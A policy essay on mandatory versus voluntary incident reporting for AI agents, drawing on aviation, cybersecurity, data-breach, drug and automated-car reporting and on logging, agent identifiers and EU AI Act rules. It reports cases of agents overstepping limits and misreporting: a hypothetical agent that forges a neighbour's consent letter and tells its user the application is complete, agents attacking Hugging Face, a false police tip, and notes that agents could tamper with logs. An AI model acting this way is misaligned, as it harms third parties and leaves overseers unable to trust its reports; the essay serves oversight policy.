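In mid-October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency asked for marketing materials and reportedly planned to question top executives. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer protection law the previous day.

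OpenAI and Anthropic had published more about their agents' misbehaviour than any other developer. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that, while reporting stayed almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteered information would face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

But the subpoenas don't show that candour led to the FTC's inquiry. These two companies also had the best-known incidents, and Hugging Face, Reuters and the Australian government had exposed some of OpenAI's. The inquiry began in the summer, before Anthropic's October report. Engadget's source expected the agency to send demands to other AI companies later.

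The subpoenas are decent evidence that developers have something to fear, but they do not show that fear has made reports worse. There are too few reports of similar incidents from before and after the subpoenas to compare. Some of the slowest and least detailed disclosures came before them, including OpenAI's seven short updates in July and its late email to Services Australia. In the same month as the subpoenas, Anthropic gave METR staff much deeper access to its systems, which a company would be unlikely to do if its lawyers had told it to say as little as possible.

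They are also an awkward example for opponents of a mandate, because the FTC acted in a country where reporting was still mostly voluntary. Investigators don't need a reporting law to use a company's published account against it. Companies that stay silent also face legal risk, and not only from the FTC. CNA notes that the Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and computer-crime laws if it thought a company had recklessly allowed an agent to commit a crime.

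A frightened developer can stay silent in a voluntary system, but a duty would require it to send at least a thin report. The county with the bogus garage application would rather have that than nothing. However, a duty might displace some of the fuller accounts that companies now volunteer. Once a company has filed the date and a short plain statement, its lawyers may advise it to stop there. Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report later when rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident. The developer could then warn people before it knew exactly what had gone wrong, but the later report would still contain the admissions that worry its lawyers.

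### How much leniency is enough?

Governments can make those admissions less costly. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how large the discount for confessing should be. Let s be the penalty for an offender that the authorities catch, p the chance that they catch it, and r the penalty for one that confesses. An offender that cares only about money confesses if:

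r ≤ p × s.

Suppose a careless developer faces a $10 million penalty and a 10% chance of being caught. It expects to pay $1 million on average, so it will confess if the penalty for confessing, r, is $1 million or less. Setting r at exactly $1 million leaves the deterrent unchanged, because carelessness still costs the developer $1 million on average.

The regulator saves money, though. If 20 of 100 developers have broken the rules and the regulator investigates a tenth of all developers at $500,000 each, it spends $5 million. If the 20 confess, it investigates only a tenth of the other 80, which costs $4 million. It has to keep investigating even though everyone it checks is innocent, because developers confess only while they think it might catch them. The developers who confess gain too, if they prefer a certain $1 million bill to the risk of a $10 million one.

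The discount in this example is 90%, far more than most people would think of offering. If investigators overlook half of the guilty developers they examine, the discount must be larger still, and the penalty for confessing must fall to $500,000. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often too small to persuade people to come forward. They added that some offenders underestimate the risk of being caught and others don't realise they have broken a rule.

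The timing of a report also matters, and the discount should be large when the authorities have little evidence and small when they are already close to finding the culprit. On that reasoning, Anthropic would have deserved generous treatment for reporting the false police tip, which the police had not noticed. OpenAI would have deserved less for admitting the Hugging Face breach, because Hugging Face was already looking for the culprit and had gone to law enforcement.

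A safe harbour that only waives the fine may not be enough. For the developer with $5 million at stake and a $1 million fine, a 10% chance of discovery makes concealment cost $600,000 on average. Reporting would still cost $5 million with the fine waived, so the developer stays silent. To make reporting worthwhile, the government would have to remove most of that $5 million as well, or threaten a far larger fine for concealment. Confidentiality can reduce the damage to the developer's reputation, but the rest may be compensation owed to people the agent harmed, who would lose that money if the government waived it.

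### What immunity gives away

Critics of safe harbours usually complain that they let careless companies off. In the model, this is true of any discount larger than necessary. If confession carries no penalty, the developer in the first example can expect to pay nothing for carelessness instead of $1 million, so an $800,000 safeguard that would have prevented the incident is no longer worth buying.

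Legislators can limit the damage by choosing what to protect. They could bar courts from using the report itself as evidence but allow evidence from other sources. Philadelphia could then still sue over a false tip using the records of its own website. Victims who would never have known about an incident without the report need more help, because protecting it might leave them with no case. The law could require the developer to notify them separately and leave that notice unprotected. It could also withhold protection from companies that report late, leave out important facts or repeat the same mistake.

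Liability protection is easiest to justify for near misses, since nobody has been hurt and so nobody loses a claim. Abraham and colleagues propose liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose near misses voluntarily. Under GovAI's plan to pilot safe harbours, nobody would have to decide in advance how much protection is needed.

A duty to report can operate alongside a safe harbour. Kaplow and Shavell cite an American environmental law that can punish a company for failing to report a hazardous spill, separately from any penalty for the spill. Hit-and-run laws treat drivers similarly. European aviation also combines a duty to report with non-punitive treatment, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026). Leniency is most useful where the developer and the regulator want different things. *The California Report on Frontier AI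 Policy* (2025) observes that companies report more readily when they share an interest in fixing the problem. A developer may willingly report that criminals are trying to steal its models, but need considerable persuasion to report that its own engineers left a test connected to the internet.

Fear of punishment is a strong argument against a duty to report when the report would be the main evidence for a fine, but a weak one against reporting duties in general. Voluntary reporters have the same fear, and they can more easily act on it by not reporting.

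### Secrets, private data and weaknesses

A useful report about an agent can contain much sensitive material. Pustozerova and colleagues drew on 23 experts to work out what information investigators need when someone attacks an agent. Their list includes the contents of the agent's memory, the tools it used and their versions, the data it could access and the messages it exchanged with other agents. They think this information could also help with incidents that an agent causes itself. But it could help a competitor copy the product or an attacker break into it, and the messages may contain customers' personal data. The experts warned that reports could leak and that attackers might target the reporting system.

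The developer in the garage example could leave most of this out. The county needs to know what the agent submitted and when. Other developers need to know that the agent looked for a live site when its practice copy failed. Neither needs to know how the developer trained the model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends sharing details of a model's design and training only with government, and sometimes only with particular agencies. Developers and outside experts would receive a description of the incident, with the company's name removed where necessary.

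Removing a company's name from a report doesn't always hide its identity. Anyone who read an anonymous report of agents attacking Hugging Face in July would have known whose agents they were. Reducing a report to coarse categories, another option that Pustozerova and colleagues raise, protects the company's identity better but hides patterns across companies.

Software weaknesses need different handling because they are usually less dangerous once fixed. A monitoring body can tell the owner at once and wait before telling anyone else. Customers' data is a longer-lasting problem, and European privacy law still applies to an incident report. It is usually safest for the developer to keep the full transcript and send an extract, provided the law also stops it from deleting the original.

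The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. From January 2027, a developer with a serious enough incident may have to report it to five offices, two in Illinois and one each in California, New York and the EU. If each office independently had a 2% chance of a serious leak every year, the annual chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. One well-protected recipient that passed on only what the others needed would be safer, though a thief who broke into it would find everything in one place.

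Voluntary reports can leak too, but a volunteer can refuse to deal with an office whose security it doubts. Any mandate takes away that choice, which is a small drawback for a short notice about a bogus application but a large one for a continuous feed of raw activity records. A government should not demand such records if it can't keep them safe.

### Too many reports

The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A law could count these as 19 incidents, ten incidents or one. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem, and they note that staff who check automated alerts already have a heavy workload.

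Software can sort the reports, but it works poorly when serious ones are very rare. Suppose a monitoring body receives 10,000 reports, of which 100 are serious, and its software catches 95% of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 590 reports, and about one in six is serious. If the body receives a million reports, 100 of them still serious, the software flags about 50,000, of which roughly one in 530 is serious. Staff would probably stop reading carefully long before they finished.

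Heavy fines can make this worse. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that an odd event legally counts as an incident. If the chance of discovery is 10% and the fine is $15 million, staying silent costs $30,000 on average. If a report costs $5,000, the developer will send one even though it is almost sure that nobody needs it. Large fines that discourage concealment therefore also encourage pointless reports, unless the law clearly defines an incident.

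Kaplow and Shavell recognised that some offences are too minor to be worth reporting. Few people would want the police to process a confession for every illegal left turn. But their calculation covers only the cost of enforcing the law, and a monitoring body also wants to learn from the reports it receives. Together, a thousand trivial applications from agents that couldn't load a practice site would reveal a fault that no single clerk could see.

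Legislators can keep that information without requiring a written account of every minor incident. Developers could report serious incidents promptly and in full, and send a monthly count of minor ones, grouped by what the agent did and which safeguard failed. Arnold and Llerena similarly favour a wide definition of an incident where the report is short and a narrow one where it is burdensome. They would also let regulators revise the list of reportable events, because some types become less important to report once people understand them.

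A monitoring body needs people to read the reports it receives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found that reporting systems work well when agencies have enough staff to review reports and can easily change what they ask for. It suggests requiring reports from developers while letting users report voluntarily, which would limit mandatory reporting to a few companies with staff to prepare the reports.

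The risk of overloading the monitoring body is a reason to avoid a duty that demands a separate, detailed report of every uninstructed action. It would be a reason against any duty only if the body could not read even the serious reports. A voluntary system can be overloaded too, and its staff can't require companies to leave out trivial reports and send the serious ones.

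## What happened in other industries?

Pilots, drug makers, carmakers and companies that lose customers' data already report their failures, some by choice and some because the law requires it. Most of the evidence on how well this works is counts of reports, and only a few studies measure harm. A count can rise because people are more willing to report, because the law covers more kinds of event, or because more is going wrong.

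### Voluntary reports in American aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way of warning TWA's. The crash led to the first American reporting system, according to *Learning from Incidents* (2007), a talk by Christensen, a director at Denmark's aviation regulator.

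Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes they have made or seen to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes anything that identifies the writer. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, can't use the report to punish anyone. Airlines must separately report certain accidents and collisions, which are rare and hard to hide. ASRS also collects mistakes that caused no harm.

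Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine American industries, say the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received more than 2 million reports between 1975 and 2023, or about 40,000 a year. They add that it has revealed hazards that no other source had detected. Flying became far safer over those decades, but aircraft, radar and training also improved, so the total doesn't measure how much of the gain came from ASRS. It also doesn't measure how many mistakes pilots left unreported.

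A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA under a mainly voluntary system. This is the best result for voluntary reporting in any of these industries. But pilots are rarely at fault for these collisions, which often leave damage that a mechanic will notice. The FAA also did not rely on a single source, since air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

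The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS with much less success. NASA ran this programme too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. The count includes a national passenger railway and a short freight line as one company each, so it may understate how many workers the programme covered. One likely reason for the lower uptake is that railway workers could use the programme only if their employer had joined, whereas pilots can report to NASA without asking anyone.

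### Denmark's 980 reports

Advocates of compulsory but non-punitive reporting often cite Denmark. The usual account is that a new law increased reports from air traffic controllers there from 15 a year to 980.

Before the law, reporting was voluntary. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information act forced the aviation regulator to release the contents of reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator extra information. By 1998, according to Christensen, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article in an online aviation safety reference, adds that fear of sanctions kept people from reporting "losses of separation", in which two aircraft come closer than the rules allow.

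The new law, which took effect in August 2001, required pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports to report, and they could be fined if they didn't. Anyone who reported within 72 hours gained immunity from prosecution and discipline over the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The law also made it an offence for officials to disclose a report. An employer could still retrain a controller or take one off duty, but not as a punishment.

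Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for an international conference, records a rise of more than 75% in reports about flight operations, and a total of 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Reports continued at an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007. Some of the 75% rise may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If reports were still at their 1998 level when the law took effect, a 75% rise would have brought them to only 88% of the 1996 level.

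The figure of 980 covers only air traffic controllers, not Danish aviation as a whole, because it comes from a 2003 account by Peter Nørbjerg, the head of incident investigation at Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) repeats the figure. According to the same passage, reported losses of separation rose from 15 to between 40 and 50.

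Both comparisons start from the same figure of 15. The old system probably collected little except losses of separation, while the new law required controllers to report many other events, such as radio failures and departures from procedure. If so, the like-for-like increase was about threefold, and most of the apparent 65-fold increase came from a longer list of reportable events. Denmark's paper supports this reading, since it says the controllers' reports included a type of event that nobody had reported before.

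A threefold rise is still large, but the three changes happened together, so nobody can say how much of it came from making reporting mandatory. The best evidence on this is the fall after 1997. Reporting was voluntary both before and after the regulator released the reports, so the loss of confidentiality was probably enough by itself to halve the number filed.

### Did Danish flying become safer?

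The best Danish evidence concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it shouldn't be. In autumn 2002 the regulator ran a campaign about them for pilots, flying clubs and others. Christensen reports 23 incursions involving private aircraft in 2002, 52 in 2003, 31 in 2004, 18 in 2005 and 9 in 2006.

The average number of reports of all kinds in those later years was about the same as in 2002, so pilots had probably not just grown tired of reporting. The improvement looks real, but the problem was mainly at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights, and a fall in traffic there could have had the same effect. An early count would also have been misleading, because anyone who had stopped counting in 2003 would have concluded that incursions more than doubled after the campaign.

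Safety can also improve without better reporting. FlightGlobal quoted Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic control, on an independent study of safety in the years after fatal collisions at Milan in 2001 and Überlingen in 2002. The study found that safety had improved in every respect except the rate of incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol said these had not improved because most European states lacked legal protection for people who report.

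### Sharing cyberthreats by choice

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free American service through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of cyberattacks, called indicators, such as the internet address an attack came from. CISA created it in 2016, after a 2015 law set up a voluntary sharing process and gave companies some protection from lawsuits over what they shared. A voluntary feed of AI activity records might look much like AIS.

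The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The office is the department's internal watchdog, and CISA is part of the department.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
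| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

One participant can account for almost all of a year's change in the number of indicators shared. Sharing collapsed in 2022 when a federal agency that had contributed about 9 million indicators stopped. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity company joined in March and supplied 89% of one of the service's main collections and 83% of another. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been at most about 2.3 million.

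More indicators did not necessarily mean better protection. An earlier audit, DHS Office of Inspector General (2022), found that CISA had made little progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while participation was still growing. Participants interviewed for the 2025 audit called the service useful, but only ten of the 135 the auditors approached responded, and those who valued it least may have been least likely to reply.

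The legal protection wasn't enough to keep participants. But the inspector general partly blamed CISA for not doing enough to recruit participants, and a better-run service might have kept more of them. The case therefore doesn't prove that voluntary sharing fails.

### The cyberattack duty that has not started

Congress passed a mandatory alternative in March 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Organisations in 16 sectors, including energy, healthcare and finance, will have to tell CISA about a substantial cyberattack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

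No organization has yet had to file a report under CIRCIA, the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents. The duty depends on detailed rules from CISA, which missed its legal deadline in October 2025 and then targets in May and September 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October and that it was still under review there on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

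Companies had objected to the cost, to the number of organisations covered and to the overlap with other federal reporting rules. These are reasonable objections to a rule for 316,000 organisations, and they help explain why the rule, with its 72-hour reporting deadline, has taken years to write. Reporting is still voluntary about five years after Congress voted to make it mandatory, so we can't yet use CIRCIA to judge whether compulsion improves security.

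### Laws on stolen data

American data breach laws provide the best evidence about harm. They require a company to tell people when it loses their personal information, and some also require it to tell a state official. California passed the first law in 2002, and Alabama and South Dakota passed the last in 2018, according to *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023). Researchers could therefore compare states with and without a law over those 16 years.

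*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average between 2002 and 2009. It also attributed at most 35% of known identity theft to breaches, which would make the overall reduction about 2%. Even that estimate is uncertain, because an earlier draft by the same researchers found no statistically significant effect, according to *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008), a blog post from HP's research laboratory that quotes the draft. An effect this small may only be detectable with more data, but it could also depend on choices made in the analysis.

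Who receives a data breach notice may matter more than the notice itself. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2022) found that the basic duty to tell consumers had only a small effect, while a duty to tell state regulators cut identity theft reports by about 10%. Wei and Heim suggest that the prospect of telling a regulator deterred careless practices. They also cite a later Kesari paper that found complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole for stolen encrypted data.

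Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches instead raised identity theft reports by 4%, possibly because people who receive many warnings about harmless breaches start to ignore them. But Kesari measured complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, and a warning letter can also prompt somebody to check a bank statement and complain about a theft they would otherwise have missed. The 4% rise could therefore reflect better detection. The same effect would mean that the 10% fall in reports understates the fall in thefts, because the notices would also have prompted extra complaints.

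Supporters of these laws usually expected customers to punish companies for breaches. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, tested this with the 2014 breach at Home Depot, an American chain of home improvement stores, in which criminals stole 56 million card numbers. Shoppers could leave most easily where the rival chain Lowe's had a store nearby, so the researchers compared 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's with 114 that were farther away, over 20 weeks around the disclosure. They found no sign that the first group lost sales.

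The result fits the earlier evidence that people don't punish silence or bad news as much as economists expected, but it covers only one breach and only debit card payments through one bank. The sales estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 16%, although the estimate for store visits makes a fall of much more than 5% unlikely. A journalist, Brian Krebs, revealed the breach before Home Depot did, so the result doesn't show what happens to a company that is first to disclose its own breach.

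Warnings may still help the people who receive them, for example by prompting them to cancel a card whose number has leaked. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) compared American victims of identity theft and found that those whom a company had told about a breach often lost less than those who had not been told. The gap was much smaller after 2016, and the two groups may have suffered different kinds of theft, so the notices may not explain the whole difference.

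### Medicines and medical devices

In the United States, companies that make drugs and medical devices must report serious problems to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while reporting is mostly voluntary for doctors and patients. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database are mandatory reports from device makers.

The 90% figure does not measure how much of the harm the duty captures, because a manufacturer seldom sees its product fail. It usually hears about a failure from a doctor or patient who chose to get in touch, and many doctors and patients never do. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated what share of harmful reactions never reached official reporting systems. The median estimate was 94%. Many of those reactions were mild or already well known, so regulators probably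 lost less than 94% of the information they needed.

Suppose doctors notice 1,000 reactions to a drug and report 6% of them, all to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer obeys the law, the FDA receives 60 reports. Doubling the fine for manufacturers would not add any reports, while persuading doctors to report 12% would double the total.

A duty that covers only AI developers would have the same weakness whenever a deployer notices an incident first. People also tend to complain to the company they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. For AI, the company people deal with directly is often the one that runs the app or website they used, and it may not have trained the model.

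### Crashes of automated cars

In June 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, which drive the car themselves, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake under a human's supervision. The order covered a crash if the system had been on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

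The order originally gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes, but a revision that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days. The revision also stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that had qualified only because a vehicle needed towing, and it set a threshold of $1,000 in property damage for minor crashes of automated cars. The number of reported crashes could therefore fall after June 2025 even if the cars crashed as often as before.

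Report counts are no more reliable for comparing companies than for comparing years. When NHTSA first published its driver-assistance data, in 2022, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported crashes. But Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they automatically sent it data after a crash, while some other carmakers had to wait to hear from an owner or the police. If two carmakers each had 100 crashes, and one heard about 90 and the other about 20, the better-informed company would look four and a half times as dangerous. The reports also omit how many miles each company's cars had driven with the system on. A raw count of AI incidents would be similarly unfair to a developer that searched its logs thoroughly.

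Companies do not always tell the truth in the reports the order requires. In October 2023, a driverless car owned by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, whom another car had just knocked into its path, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which the car's cameras had recorded. Within about three weeks of the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and admitted in a separate criminal case that it had filed a false report. Because the order required Cruise to report in writing, prosecutors had a statement they could compare with the video.

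Vaguer demands had let carmakers give less useful answers. Wei and Heim describe earlier NHTSA investigations in which it was unclear which documents about safety defects manufacturers had to hand over. Manufacturers gave confusing answers or denied that the problems affected safety, and one later recalled its cars for the faults NHTSA had identified.

### Can one body both learn and punish?

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because the two aims usually call for opposite designs. Learning requires frank accounts of small mistakes, while holding companies responsible requires names and evidence. Most of the industries they studied therefore use separate systems. Regulators generally run the compulsory ones for companies, while agencies that can't punish anyone usually collect reports for learning. The FAA alone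 has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

Denmark is the main exception, because the regulator that licensed pilots also received their reports. It still got thousands a year, apparently because the law barred anyone, including the regulator, from using a report to punish its author. Britain used a milder form of separation, in which one department of the regulator handled reports and took no part in regulating companies or individuals.

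A regulator's promise of leniency is weaker than a law. New Zealand also had compulsory reporting, and its aviation regulator tried to act only against recklessness, but carelessness remained an offence under aviation law. According to the Global Aviation Information Network, the regulator believed this was why many people still hesitated to report.

Fear affects what people report as well as whether they report. Patient Safety and Quality Healthcare's *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) describes two years at an unnamed organisation with 1,400 employees. At first, operators reported mistakes to their managers, because colleagues would probably have exposed them if they hadn't. They confessed readily but said as little as possible, and one admitted giving a false account that suited both sides. After the organisation let them report in confidence to a safety team of fellow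 operators, it received more reports, and more useful ones.

The operators reported more mainly because they could now make a difference, and secondarily because they were protected from punishment. The study relies on interviews at one organisation and gives no totals, but its finding matches what happened on the railways, where some companies left a protected system because they saw no results. The finding also suggests that AI companies would report more willingly to a body that told them what it had done with their last report.

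### What carries over to AI

A reporting mandate is easier to run for frontier AI because there are very few developers. CISA has to write definitions that suit 316,000 organisations, while an AI regulator could discuss a doubtful case with every developer in a week. A single point of contact would also be easy to arrange. The US Coast Guard runs a centre that takes one report of a chemical spill or rail accident and forwards it to the agencies concerned. A similar centre for AI could spare a developer from reporting the same incident to five offices.

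Having few developers also creates problems. AIS lost most of its data when one participant left, and a voluntary AI system with six members would be just as vulnerable to a departure. Confidentiality is harder to keep than in Denmark, where one pilot could go unidentified among more than 6,000 licence holders. Researchers needed data from dozens of states to detect a 6% or 10% change in identity theft. With so few AI developers, researchers may never be able to measure whether a reporting law reduced harm.

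Denmark gave immunity to individuals, whereas most AI reporting rules concern companies. Similar immunity could encourage an engineer to admit to leaving a test connected to the internet, but it would not settle whether the company should pay for any damage. Wei and Heim also note that unions help to run some American aviation programmes, while AI companies have almost no unions, and that competition may make AI developers less willing to share information.

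AI systems change much faster than airports. The Danish regulator could track incursions for five years, mostly at a single airport. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period, so incidents could fall because a warning worked or because the developer retired the model responsible. Reports about the model's surroundings, such as contractors, test environments and permissions, should stay useful for longer. A list of reportable events that took as long to finish as CIRCIA's rules would probably describe models no longer in use.

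Aviation's greatest advantage in incident reporting may be that someone else usually sees what happened. When two aircraft come too close, both crews and a controller may notice, and radar records it. Under Danish law, if a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller can avoid punishment only by reporting it too, so staying silent is riskier than reporting.

Some AI incidents have a second witness of this kind, but others, such as the models' private notes at OpenAI, leave traces only inside the developer. For those, the 91% reporting rate for bird strikes is a poor guide to what volunteers would report. Drug reactions, which doctors and patients can easily fail to connect with a medicine, are probably a closer comparison.

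## Should AI agents have to report their own activity?

Pilots and doctors have to notice a problem before they can report it, but software can record every step an AI agent takes, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that this could make agents' actions easier to trace than those of people who act for others. An AI agent isn't a legal person, though, so it can't owe a legal duty. A rule that "agents must report" would instead oblige some company or individual to run agents whose software keeps records and reports some of them.

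### Three records of one forged letter

Suppose a builder uses an agent to apply for a garage permit. The county asks for a letter of consent from the neighbour. The agent can't find one, so it writes one in the neighbour's name, uploads it and tells the builder that the application is complete.

The software that connects the agent to its tools can log the search for the letter, the new file and the upload. The agent doesn't write this log, although an agent with enough access may be able to tamper with it. The county's website also logs the application and the letter, but not how the letter was created. DseWiki's edit history was a log of this kind. The agent's closing message is its own account, and here it is misleading.

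Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, considered both kinds of log useful. The deployer's log better shows the agent's overall behaviour, and the service's log what the agent did to that service. They also examined identifiers and real-time monitoring, but called for more research before anyone adopted these measures.

### From an action to a shared record

Connecting the builder's log with the county's first requires an identifier that the agent's software attaches to everything the agent sends. The identifier should belong to one running copy of the agent, because two copies of the same model can have different users and instructions. If the agent starts helper agents, their identifiers should link back to its own. A cryptographic signature can stop another agent from copying its identifier.

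Someone then has to link the identifier to the builder. Chan, Wei and colleagues call this "identity binding" in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025). The county doesn't need to see the builder's name, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for an investigation, as internet providers can do with their customers' details.

Next, the builder's software and the county's website both store the identifier with each action, so that an investigator can match the two logs. An event filter, a program with a list of reportable events, checks new entries in the builder's log. It might catch the forged letter if its list includes documents written in another person's name, but not if it lists only events such as file deletions.

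When the filter finds a match, the software sends the shared monitoring body the identifier, the time, the type of action and the service affected. The builder can keep the letter itself until an investigator asks for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly separates what belongs in a report from what developers and deployers should only keep available.

The identifier is most useful when the filter misses the letter. If the same agent has uploaded forged letters in 12 counties, and each county has a 20% chance of noticing, there is a 93% chance that at least one notices and reports it. On its own, that report reveals only one bad application, but an identifier lets the monitoring body ask the other 11 counties to look for the same number.

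Parts of this system already exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats identifiers for individual agents and a full log of their actions as basic controls, and notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires such logging. In August 2026 companies proposed a voluntary scheme called SAFE, which the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* describes as a way to collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would preserve prompts, tool calls, identities and permissions, and send a first report within four business days. But SAFE is a draft, and companies would send reports after an event. In 2025, Chan and colleagues still considered it an open question whether there should be a registry in which a county could look up an unfamiliar agent.

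### Who should have to report?

Suppose the builder itself set up the agent, using a model from a large developer and machines rented from a separate cloud company. Four parties would then hold different information about what happened.

| Party | What it can see | What it probably can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts and replies, if its contract lets it keep them | Whether the neighbour had consented |
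| Deployer (the builder) | Its own instructions, the software log and the agent's closing message | Forged letters from other builders' agents |
| Cloud host | Who rented the machine and when it contacted the county | What the agent sent |
| Receiving service (the county) | The application and the letter | How the agent produced the letter |

The building firm is the best candidate for the main duty to report because it chose the task, gave the agent its permissions and has the most complete log. But a small firm won't read thousands of log entries, and the agent has told it that all is well. The duty would work only if the firm's software kept the log and ran the filter automatically.

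The developer is better placed to supply that software than to file the report. It could offer logging that is on by default, but it may be unable to see the agent's work if the customer's contract bars it from keeping data. The county sees the harm first, but it would be unfair to fine the county for not reporting what someone else's agent did to it. The county mainly needs an easy way to report and a reason to think someone will respond.

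Cloud hosts are attractive targets for regulation because they are few and large, and can usually identify who rented a machine. But if the law made them look for forged letters, they would have to read their customers' files. A narrower duty to record customers' identities and release them for a proper investigation would provide most of the benefit with much less intrusion.

So the duty should probably be split, and the split has to be settled beforehand. Otherwise each of the four could reasonably assume that another had reported the letter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that nobody has to find a single decisive culprit afterwards.

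### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act will require automatic logging in high-risk systems, including some agents, from December 2027 at the earliest. Articles 19 and 26 require a system's provider and its deployer to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The provider is the company that supplies the finished system, which may not be the company that trained the model. A national authority can demand the provider's logs, but nobody has to send them in routinely. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider and the authorities.

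Most agents could fall outside these rules, because a system is high-risk mainly if its intended use is on a list that includes education and the administration of justice. The builder's permit agent is probably not high-risk. A homeowner using the same agent for her own garage would not count as a deployer, since the Act's definition excludes personal use.

General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their makers don't know what customers will do with them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines from May 2026 that would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excluded high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer would not be enough if the other materials made such uses look feasible and foreseeable. If the final guidelines keep this position, the logging rules could cover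 many more agents than the list suggests.

Even a high-risk agent's log may not be much use to outsiders. The deployer has to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, so vague instructions can lead to weak monitoring. The Act's logging articles don't require an identifier that a website could store with its own records. The companies that run the tools an agent uses also fall outside the Act's main categories. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this perhaps the hardest part of the "many-hands problem", in which no participant has a complete view of the risk. They suggest pooling information already collected under the Act in the AI Office or another central body. That would help, but the central body could not match an agent's actions across companies unless their logs shared an identifier.

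### How reliable are agents' own accounts?

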